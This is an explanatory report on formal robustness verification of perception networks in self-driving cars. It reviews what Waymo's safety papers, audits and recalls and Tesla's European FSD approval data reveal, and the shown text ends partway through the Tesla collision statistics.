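# Formal robustness verification of perception in autonomous vehicles: what Waymo, Tesla and other makers have made public

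## What it would mean to verify a perception network formally

Formal robustness verification means proving mathematically that a neural network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a defined set. Self-driving cars rely on neural networks to find the pedestrians, vehicles, lanes and signs around them. A proof could establish, for example, that a network still detects a certain pedestrian in every slightly altered version of a photograph, including versions no camera has taken. Researchers have published proofs of this general kind since at least 2017. It is much harder to find out what carmakers do with the networks in their own vehicles, partly because they choose what to publish and partly because the industry uses "verification" for several different things.

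Some cars depend on the perception network more than others. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises at all times. At Level 4, the system drives without relying on a human to take over, but only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. Regulators use the ODD too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger one for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to another state regulator. If a perception network misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake at Level 2, but at Level 4 some other part of the system has to catch the mistake.

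Makers of driverless cars justify their systems with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes it as a formal way to explain how a company decides that a vehicle can go on public roads without a driver. "Formal" here means documented and orderly. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley to what were then draft UN rules, adds that the maker must show it has identified and mitigated the hazards. A safety case can include a mathematical proof about a perception network as evidence, alongside road tests and simulations, but it does not have to contain any proofs.

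### From pixels to a decision

A perception network turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and produces objects, semantic information and "embeddings", which are lists of numbers that later stages can use but that mean little to a human reader. Those later stages predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. Developers can instead train an end-to-end network to go from sensor data to a driving path or command. Such a network has no separately specified perception output, so there may be no list of objects to prove anything about.

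A perception network performs a large number of simple calculations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard arrangement, in which each node takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. After many layers, the network produces a score for, say, "pedestrian", and a threshold turns the score into a decision.

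A change too faint to see, spread over thousands of pixels, can push thousands of terms in these sums in the same direction and bring the score below the threshold. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The alteration can also be physical. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) cites research in which light vandalism to a stop sign could make a vehicle's vision system miss it.

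### Local robustness

Nobody can write down in mathematics what a pedestrian looks like, which is the reason for training a network in the first place. It follows, as Albarghouthi argues, that proving a vision network fully correct is unrealistic. What remains possible is to state narrower properties and prove those. The most studied of them is local robustness. Take an image x and a distance ε. A network is locally robust at x if:

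*for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the decision on x′ equals the decision on x.*

The double bars denote the distance between two images, commonly measured as the largest change in any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white and ε is 0.1, the input set contains every image x′ whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of their counterparts in x. The specification is the requirement on the output. An x′ that violates it is a counterexample, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the property.

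This definition of robustness requires only that the network make the same decision on x and on every neighbouring image, so a network that misses the pedestrian in all of them still counts as robust. A useful claim must also state that the decision on x is correct. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) does this by starting from a correctly labelled sample. The choice of input set matters just as much. Stickers on a stop sign change a few patches of the image by a large amount, so a set that lets each pixel change only slightly does not include the defaced sign. Covering it would require a different set, such as all images in which the pixels of a given patch take any value.

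Katz and colleagues point out that local robustness concerns individual input points and need not carry over to points that nobody has checked. This is a serious restriction for a moving car, because shifting the camera by a few centimetres moves every edge in the picture and changes many pixels sharply. The next frame will therefore usually fall outside the neighbourhood of the last one, even though a person would call the two pictures the same. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs across a whole region. Their solver could check this version only for networks of a few dozen nodes, whereas it could handle several hundred nodes for the local version.

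The result of a verification can also depend on the limits chosen for it. In the same 2017 work, Katz and colleagues tested a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU nodes. They let each test input vary by up to 0.018 and asked whether the network's confidence in any possible answer could shift by more than a set limit. At one test point, the solver took five seconds to find a counterexample for a limit of 0.01. For a limit of 0.03 at the same point, it proved the property after more than ten hours of sequential computing. Those run times are out of date, but anyone who reads that a network is "verified robust" still needs to know the equivalent limits, because every network passes if its inputs aren't allowed to vary.

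### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a toy detector computes its pedestrian score from two inputs, a and b, by the formula ReLU(2a − b), and reports a pedestrian when the score is at least 0.4. In the original image, a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. If each input can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3]. The verification problem is to determine whether the detector reports the pedestrian for every combination of a and b in those ranges.

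Interval arithmetic answers by computing with ranges in place of single numbers:

- Doubling a gives 2a in [0.8, 1.2].
- Negating b swaps the ends of its range, so −b lies in [−0.3, −0.1].
- Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends puts 2a − b in [0.5, 1.1].
- ReLU never turns a larger number into a smaller one, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends, and since both are positive the range stays [0.5, 1.1].

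The lowest possible score is 0.5, which is above 0.4, so the detector reports the pedestrian for all of the infinitely many pairs in the input set. Researchers call this property certified, meaning that a verifier has proved it for the stated input set. Certification in this sense does not imply approval by a regulator.

Researchers call this method bound propagation because it carries a range for each value forward through the network, layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) applied the interval version to image classifiers, enclosing all the values each layer could take in a box.

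A tester, by contrast, might try a at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with b at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All nine combinations pass, but strictly speaking this shows nothing about the values in between. With a formula this short, it is easy to see that the worst case is the corner where a is 0.4 and b is 0.3. A real network's slope can change at every ReLU, and its worst input can be anywhere in the set. Trying every input is impractical too. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of a standard handwritten-digit picture, has 784 pixels. If each pixel can stay the same or change by one grey level, there are at least 2^784 images to try, which is more than 10^236, and car cameras produce far larger images.

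Road testing still has an advantage, because it exercises the real camera and computer on whatever the street contains, while a proof covers only the set of inputs someone specified.

### Sound, complete, and true of the network in the car

The toy proof worked because the ranges stayed tight, but often they don't. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that takes an input x between 0 and 1, negates it, and adds the result back to x. The output is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats x and −x as unrelated quantities and returns the range [−1, 1]. That range is too loose to prove a true specification such as "the output stays at or above −0.5". Splitting the input range in half and bounding each half separately proves the specification here, and modern solvers combine such splits (branch and bound) with tighter linear bounds.

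A verifier can give three answers: true, false or unknown. A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always decides, given enough time. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use interval arithmetic as their example of an incomplete method. When the lower bound falls below the required value and the upper bound does not, interval arithmetic can neither prove the property nor refute it. Repeated splitting can make the method complete but takes more computation. The verification problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, and a solver that works through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs faces up to 2^n cases for n ReLUs.

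Soundness is the most important property for safety. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is useful but unsound, because it will certify a bad network if the search was too short. The annual competition for these tools scores them accordingly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer.

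Even a sound proof may concern a slightly different network from the one in the vehicle, because verifiers assume exact real arithmetic and computers round. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision, and the order of the additions can also change a result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A proof about the mathematical model therefore doesn't automatically hold for the network running on a chip, and a careful claim should also name the hardware and number format. The paper doesn't show that ordinary networks stray far from their mathematical models, since these networks were deliberately sabotaged.

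### Four activities called "verification"

The proofs discussed so far concern a neural network with given weights, a set of inputs and a specification. People in the self-driving industry also use "verification", and sometimes "formal verification", for three other activities.

One kind of formal verification proves that chips or conventional software work as designed. Waymo has advertised for a *Senior Formal Verification Engineer* to join the team that designs its custom silicon, with experience in proving the correctness of circuits such as floating-point adders and multipliers. Tesla has advertised for someone to do similar work on its AI chips, using model checking (an exhaustive search through a design's possible states), equivalence checking or theorem proving. An *Experienced Formal Verification Engineer* at Mobileye, the Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, would "prove hardware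 correctness". The robotaxi company Zoox has sought a *Senior/Staff Software Systems Engineer* to apply formal methods to safety-critical vehicle software. These proofs are worth doing, but they don't show that a perception network detects what it should. A proof that a multiplier works correctly holds whatever weights the engineers load, including those of a network that fails to detect a child in a dark coat.

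Regulators and systems engineers usually use "verification" more broadly, to mean checking by any suitable method that a product meets its requirements. A paper that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA submitted to a UN working group in October 2026, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), proposes a possible guidance chapter on "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies". The global rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 also include a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but neither phrase implies a mathematical proof.

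Testing and formal methods can overlap. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes how researchers wrote a formal description of a hesitating pedestrian and a formal safety property for the car. Software then ran more than 1,000 simulated encounters and found several dozen violations. When researchers repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a robotic dummy, there were several unsafe runs and one collision. Although the specification was mathematical, a search that found no violations would not have proved anything about the cases it skipped.

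The remaining activity is the runtime check, in which software in the moving vehicle tests an output before the car uses it. Waymo writes that a separate onboard layer "verifies the trajectories" that its learned model generates. Such a check evaluates one planned path at a time, in the current situation, and can reject a path that would hit a known object. It doesn't guarantee how the perception network will behave on other inputs. If the check uses the same list of objects as the planner, it will also miss any pedestrian absent from that list. Fremont and colleagues discuss a related runtime monitor, which detects when a car is leaving its ODD and triggers a safe fallback. They consider it necessary because guarantees made at design time hold only inside the ODD.

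### What would count as public evidence

A maker's statement that its system is "verified" proves little by itself because the word has so many meanings. Public evidence that a company formally verifies its perception networks can be ranked by how much an outsider could check.

The lowest level of claim is a general assurance, such as Waymo's statement that safety should be "proven, not just promised". The same post reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. That is a substantial claim about the whole vehicle's record on the road, but it has no bearing on whether anyone has proved a property of the perception network over an input set. The slogan doesn't specify an input set either.

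A described process is more informative because the company explains which methods its engineers apply, to which components, and at what stage of development. If it said that engineers run a named verifier on the pedestrian detector before each release, readers would know that the work involved formal proof about a neural network, but not what the results were.

A result on a research network comes next. The 2017 aircraft study belongs here because it reports the network, the allowed disturbance, the property and the verdict at each of five points. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), which concerns a network that steers a car, belongs here too. Results like these show what the methods can do, and other people can try to reproduce them. They don't transfer to a production network with a different design and weights, even if the same company built both. A proof applies to a network with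 specific weights, and retraining changes those weights.

The strongest evidence would be a result on a deployed network that names the network version, the input set, the specification and the outcome. The competition rules that Ladner and colleagues set out are a useful model for the level of detail, since each problem consists of one network file, one property with its conditions on input and output, and a time limit. To take an invented example, a carmaker might state that it ran a verifier on release 12 of its pedestrian detector, on a named chip and in a named number format, using 5,000 recorded images with every pixel free to change by up to two grey levels. It would then report that the verifier proved continued detection for 4,100 images, found counterexamples for 300 and ran out of time on 600. A real statement like this would still leave open how well the 5,000 images represent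 the ODD, but it would give critics specific claims to dispute.

The absence of such a statement does not show that a company does nothing. Makers have reasons to keep engineering results private. The network is a trade secret, and a list of counterexamples could help attackers and plaintiffs. A regulator may also see documents that the public does not. As the chip job advertisements illustrate, a vacancy can reveal by chance in-house formal work that no safety publication mentions. Still, a company with a good proof about its pedestrian detector would have commercial reasons to announce it, so a long silence is at least weak evidence that there is none. A company may also have published no proof because its engineers have not managed to produce one. Ladner and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still call neural network verification an open problem.

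## Waymo: what its safety documents say about perception

Waymo's December 2025 post on safety that is "proven, not just promised" also describes the networks behind its service. Waymo adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to three jobs. The Driver generates driving paths, the Simulator creates artificial traffic for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic searches driving logs for poor or risky behaviour. These adapted models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce what each large "teacher" does (a process called distillation) and runs the student in its cars.

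A useful proof would have to cover the student network, because two networks that produce closely matching outputs on their training examples can still produce very different outputs on another image. Waymo does not give the size of either network.

### What the onboard layer checks

Waymo calls its perception network the sensor fusion encoder. It also uses a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and the model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lanes around the fire are physically clear. Both networks send their output to a "world decoder", which handles prediction and path planning.

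Waymo presents this design as an improvement on both purely modular and purely end-to-end designs. The components pass each other embeddings and are trained together, but the model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features. Someone could try to prove a specification about that list, such as "the output contains a pedestrian within half a metre of the true position", whereas nobody can write such a specification for an embedding. But the decoder also uses the embeddings, so even a provably correct object list would not guarantee a sensible path.

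The onboard layer that Waymo calls "separate and rigorous" verifies trajectories from the Driver's generative model, so the thing under test is a path. Call the planned path τ, the real scene s, and the scene as the perception network has reconstructed it ŝ. A trajectory check can establish, at one moment, that

*τ is safe in ŝ.*

To protect people on the street, the path τ must be safe in the actual scene s. To infer this from τ being safe in the perceived scene ŝ, someone has to show that ŝ matches s in every respect that matters to the path. A proof about perception would try to show part of that match for a whole set of inputs at once.

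It is unclear how separate the layer is from the networks that produce the path. Waymo says the explicit objects make safety validation possible while the car is driving, and it lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the world decoder's outputs. At least some of the information used in the check therefore seems to come from those same networks. Waymo may also feed the layer from an independent source, such as raw lidar returns, but the post doesn't mention one. The post also doesn't list the properties being tested, so an outsider can't tell whether the layer checks only for collisions or also for traffic violations.

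The post uses "verifying" once more, for the Critic's check in simulation that a change to the Driver has fixed a problem. This is testing rather than formal verification, in which one learned model evaluates another. The Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so if it represents a kind of object poorly, all three could handle that object badly. The obvious remedy is data from real streets, which Waymo says it feeds back into training in large quantities.

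### From the 2020 methods to the 2023 safety case

Waymo's safety papers are more abstract than the post and barely discuss neural networks. The company published its first account of its safety methods in October 2020, dividing the technology into hardware, driving behaviour and operations. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2020 paper as an overview of the methods that supply the evidence for Waymo's safety case, and of who makes the decisions. It keeps the three layers but renames the hardware layer "architectural", because it can also involve software architecture.

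"Building a Credible Case for Safety" (2023) describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper". It explains how Waymo argues for the "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in industry standards and US law. The argument starts by sorting hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational ones. An architectural hazard might be a blind spot caused by the placement of the sensors, a behavioural one might be driving too close to other people, and an operational one might be a malicious person getting into the vehicle. Of these examples, the blind spot is about the closest to a perception failure. A network that misses a plainly visible pedestrian could count as architectural or behavioural, and the paper acknowledges that the categories overlap.

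For each of its evaluation methods, Waymo claims that a stated acceptance criterion gives an explicit way to judge the car's predicted driverless performance. It supports this claim with two subclaims, that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it. Waymo's safety staff set out the argument in ordinary language, in a table with columns for evidence, limitations and counterarguments. They added the last two columns to guard against confirmation bias, a known weakness of documents that a company writes to show that its own product is safe. They acknowledge that deciding whether the evidence satisfies a criterion "can be a matter of expert judgment".

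A robustness proof would fit easily into this table. A hypothetical criterion might require that the pedestrian detector provably keeps detecting 95% of the pedestrians in a fixed image library when every pixel can change by up to two grey levels. The verifier's output would support the subclaim about evidence. The subclaim about reasonableness would be much harder to support, because someone would have to explain why two grey levels and that library are relevant to a street in Phoenix. The paper contains no evidence of this kind. It only mentions "correctness formally argued" in passing, in a list of strategies from other authors' work that also includes compliance with standards and extensive testing.

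The paper's worked example is collision avoidance testing, which compares the car with a model of an attentive human driver. Favarò and colleagues map what this method covers, which is conflicts that someone else starts while the car's systems are working normally. They grey out the rest, including conflicts that the car itself starts, and mark the signal as weaker for the most severe crashes. Readers could learn a lot from a similar map for the perception network, showing which objects, distances and weather the tests cover.

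### Twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the readiness paper, is the most concrete of the three. It sets out the criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a particular software and hardware configuration can carry passengers in a particular place. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the post announcing the paper, Waymo says this is the first time an autonomous vehicle company has publicly shared this much detail about its safety processes.

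| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Causes of hazards, down to subsystems and components | All three |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Feasibility and impact of attacks | Architectural |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its checks | All three |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Outcomes in conflicts that others start, against a reference driver | Behavioural |
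| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark | Behavioural |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing | Behavioural |
| 7. Rules of the road compliance | Scores on traffic rules, and rates of violation | Behavioural |
| 8. Vulnerable road user interactions | Conduct near pedestrians, cyclists, scooterists and motorcyclists | Behavioural |
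| 9. High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury | Behavioural |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, ranked by the worst plausible harm | Architectural, behavioural |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | All three |
| 12. Field safety | New risks that appear in service | All three |

Waymo applies six of the twelve to driving behaviour alone, and none specifically to perception. Several could still catch a perception fault.

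System safety is the most likely place for one to appear by name. Engineers trace each hazard back to its causes, which can include malfunctions, misuse, gaps in the specification and "functional insufficiencies", meaning equipment that works as built but isn't good enough for the job. These would include a network that misses people in dark clothing. For each cause without a mitigation, the engineers combine a probability with the worst plausible severity and compare the result with a risk target. If the risk is too high, they add a mitigation. For a neural network, the weak point is the probability, because a hazard analysis can record that the detector might miss a pedestrian, but engineers have to find out how often by other means.

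Under the third criterion, verification and validation, experts write requirements, each with explicit, measurable items that it must pass. One requirement could be that the car detects a pedestrian at a given distance in heavy rain. Its item could in principle be a mathematical proof, although a test on recorded data seems far more likely. Failing an item does not automatically stop a release. Waymo analyses the risk of every requirement that hasn't passed, and any risk above "Very Low" goes into the risk management process, where staff track it towards a deadline.

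Collision avoidance testing puts the car into conflicts that other road users start, such as a vehicle cutting across its path. Waymo compares the outcome with that of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a reference model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. The car scores better, the same or worse depending on whether a collision happens and how badly it would injure someone, and each group of scenarios has its own pass mark. If the test runs the perception network, a low score could result from detecting a pedestrian late or from braking slowly after prompt detection, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. If engineers replay a scenario from a ready-made list of objects, perception doesn't affect the result. The readiness paper leaves the test set-up to a separate 2022 publication.

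The fifth criterion, predicted collision risk, is the broadest. Waymo estimates how many collisions per million miles a new release will have at each level of severity, and compares that with a human rate adjusted to make the comparison fair. The estimate draws on real collisions and near misses, and on simulations of how events might have gone differently. Reviewers also check whether the release does worse than earlier ones. These checks should reveal a perception network that got much worse after retraining, provided that the simulations reproduce the conditions that trigger its errors and that those errors lead to collisions often enough.

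The paper omits all targets and quantitative benchmarks, on the ground that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. In the criterion on severe injuries, the threshold for setting priorities appears as ">X%". The paper cites others on how Waymo sets some of its targets, but readers can't tell from this one whether a given release would pass.

The decision to approve a release is a human judgement based on written reports. Each method has an owner who writes up the results for a release, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a release with limits on its mileage, locations or weather. The paper mentions driving in denser fog as a new capability that Waymo could manage in this way. Such limits are a sensible response to uncertainty about perception, and they require no proof. In California,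 the limits are now broad. Waymo's January 2026 filing describes an ODD that includes every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

The readiness paper doesn't mention formal verification of neural networks or their robustness to altered inputs. Its scope may explain why. Favarò and colleagues deliberately exclude design and development work, which is where engineers would most naturally run a verifier, and they wrote the criteria to suit any company's architecture. Waymo is familiar with formal verification, since it has advertised for specialists to apply it to its chips. Still, the omission means a release can go through the published review without anyone having proved anything about its perception network.

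### What TÜV SÜD audited

In 2025 the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. According to Waymo's announcement, the auditors spent several months on this audit and a second one of remote assistance, the service through which staff answer queries sent by cars in unusual situations.

TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors read policy documents on steps from writing a claim to finding evidence for it, and interviewed employees to check that practice matched policy. They used two benchmarks, a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard on systems and software assurance. Waymo reports that its safety case programme follows all the AVSC guidance and satisfies the ISO standard.

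Waymo has announced a successful TÜV SÜD audit of how it builds its safety argument. An outside audit is useful, particularly because the independent reviewers described in the 2023 paper all work for Waymo. But an auditor can confirm that a company attaches evidence to each claim without judging whether the evidence is good. Waymo doesn't say in the announcement whether TÜV SÜD tested a perception network, inspected its test data, reviewed the numerical targets or recalculated any collision estimate, though the auditors must have seen some of the underlying evidence.

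### The school-bus recall

Federal records of one failure are more specific than the safety papers about which part of the system went wrong. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October in response to a media report, according to its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

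Waymo explained in the recall report it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that it had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour until the prediction method changed.

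Waymo's chronology also begins on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. The company's field monitoring detected the event. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. On 2 December, the Safety Board considered, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

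On this account, the fault lay in prediction and planning. The cars were stopping for the buses, so the system had evidently detected them. Waymo adds that the sensors designed to detect people and avoid collisions "remained fully functional" as cars drove past, but working sensors don't guarantee that a network interprets their data correctly. The prediction-and-planning diagnosis is Waymo's own, but it is plausible. If it's right, no robustness proof for the school-bus detector would have prevented the problem.

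A trajectory check might have caught the mistake if it included a rule against driving past a school bus with active signals. Waymo hasn't published enough about its onboard layer to show whether the layer had such a rule, or whether the August release included the layer. Compliance with traffic rules is the seventh of the twelve criteria, so the release presumably went through a review intended to catch this kind of mistake. The mistake was caught on the road through field monitoring, which the twelfth criterion covers.

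When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its software changes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from authorities in Texas, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five weeks later, on 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin. This case looks different from the earlier ones. According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped in clear daylight and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

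That prompt concerns perception. The network may have been unable to tell whether the signals were active, or Waymo's software may routinely ask a person to confirm. The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause. Either way, a person described the scene wrongly, and a proof about the network would not cover that error. A safety case for perception at Waymo would have to include the people who answer such prompts.

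In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). The attribution to prediction and planning therefore covers only the behaviour in the 2025 recall. The cause of the later incidents as a group is an open question, and perception could be part of it.

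Two other recalls from 2026 show how hard it can be to tell from a fault's description which part of the system failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. In that case detection worked but the response was inadequate. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers up to 3,871 vehicles and may involve perception more directly, since a car has to recognise a construction zone before it can avoid it.

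### Judging the whole car by its record

Waymo's best argument for its safety is the road record of the whole car, with all its networks. In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues call for both overall crash statistics and evidence about particular situations. The crash record after a release shows whether the predictions made before it were right.

A crash record has the same advantage over a proof as road testing, and it also covers the remote assistants. Waymo's fleet had driven well over 100 million driverless miles when the company reported its more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes. In the January 2026 filing, Waymo reports fewer crashes than human benchmarks for serious injuries, any reported injury and airbag deployments. The benchmarks are for surface streets, although the California ODD also includes freeways. By the time of that filing, the company was providing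 more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week.

Waymo's perception is unlikely to be generally poor, because a car that regularly failed to detect people and vehicles could hardly have produced these figures. But the figures can't be used to calculate the perception network's error rate, because an error leads to a crash only if nothing else makes up for it. Suppose missed pedestrians caused one crash every 10 million miles. If one miss in ten led to a crash, the network would be missing a relevant pedestrian once every million miles. If only one in a thousand did, because a later frame or a cautious path usually prevented the crash, it would be missing one every 10,000 miles. The crash record would be the same in both cases, but the network's miss rate would be 100 times higher in the second.

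Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in the eight weeks between the first known event and the completion of the fix. None of these events caused a crash, so the fault did not show up in crash counts. In October 2025 NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the cars covered some 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

Waymo's own researchers make much the same point in the 2023 paper, where Favarò and colleagues warn that overall measures, taken alone, can hide poor performance in single scenarios. They class collision counts as lagging indicators and expect high confidence in such indicators to take years. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, 2023) likewise argues for combining observed crashes with other ways of estimating safety. Software changes much faster than crash data can build that confidence. The release behind the school-bus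 recall was dated 20 August and its replacement 5 November, so most of a record of more than 100 million miles comes from earlier versions. Waymo uses data from earlier configurations when it considers the data still relevant to the new one's behaviour. This is reasonable for the fleet as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a perception network with new weights fails on the same images as the old one.

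## Tesla: what its European approval file shows

Tesla's public evidence also consists mainly of driving records, but from cars with a human at the wheel. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions. Tesla classes it as Level 2, so the driver remains responsible for spotting hazards and intervening. In April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD in the Netherlands. Tesla's public *Article 39* web dashboard presents eight studies supporting the application and gives many more figures than Waymo's safety papers do.

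FSD uses eight cameras and a computer with a Tesla-designed chip. An end-to-end network, trained to imitate good human driving, produces the car's path. Tesla refers readers to a conference talk by Ashok Elluswamy, its director of AI, for a fuller account of this design. None of the eight studies measures perception on its own. They include no figure for how often the network misses a pedestrian in plain view, and no proof about its output over a set of inputs.

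### Why Tesla needed exemptions

UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for driver control assistance systems, the regulators' name for Level 2 systems such as FSD. Tesla gives three reasons why FSD doesn't comply. The first two are that the regulation restricts what a system may do and the conditions in which it may do it. The third is that FSD's network produces its path through "a continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla says makes it incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

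Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation offers a way round such conflicts for new technology. A national authority may approve a system that breaks existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is provisional and at first covers only that country, although others can accept it. Approval across the EU requires a vote by the member states. The vote also matters to other carmakers. If it succeeds, Article 40 obliges the European Commission to start changing the rules, here by proposing amendments to Regulation 171, according to *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation.

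Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let FSD start manoeuvres itself, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, on highways and on other roads. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention. The other two would allow harder cornering than the regulation permits and, in some cases, driving above the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

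Tesla's argument about probabilistic optimization is only partly convincing. A rule can limit what a neural network does even if nobody can point to the line of code that makes it give way to a cyclist. For example, the cornering rule can be written as "for every input in this set, the path's sideways acceleration stays below 3 m/s²". A verifier could use that as a specification, whether or not anyone could prove it for a network of this size. A rule about cyclists is much harder to specify, because someone would first have to define which images contain a cyclist.

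Tesla's better argument against the cornering limit is that human drivers often exceed it. Off the highway in North America, people driving Teslas with active safety features reach 3 m/s² about 816 times per 1,000 miles, compared with about 365 times for FSD. Tesla describes FSD as rarely exceeding the regulatory threshold, but its rate is about once every 2.7 miles.

### Collision rates and near misses

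The largest studies compare FSD with manual driving across Tesla's customer fleet. A collision is "major" if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a failure still counts if the driver takes over just before the crash. Between January and October 2025, North American cars with the hardware that Tesla wanted to launch in Europe drove 1.9 billion miles on FSD and had 382 major collisions.

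The table shows major collisions per million miles. The manual columns cover Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road class | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector (busier town roads) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
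| Local access (residential and service roads) | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

FSD's crash rate in North America is 40% to 69% below that of manual driving, depending on the type of road. Tesla's customers crash less in Europe, so manual driving there is a tougher comparison. FSD's North American crash rate is about the same as the European manual rate on highways and local roads, and lower on the two road classes in between.

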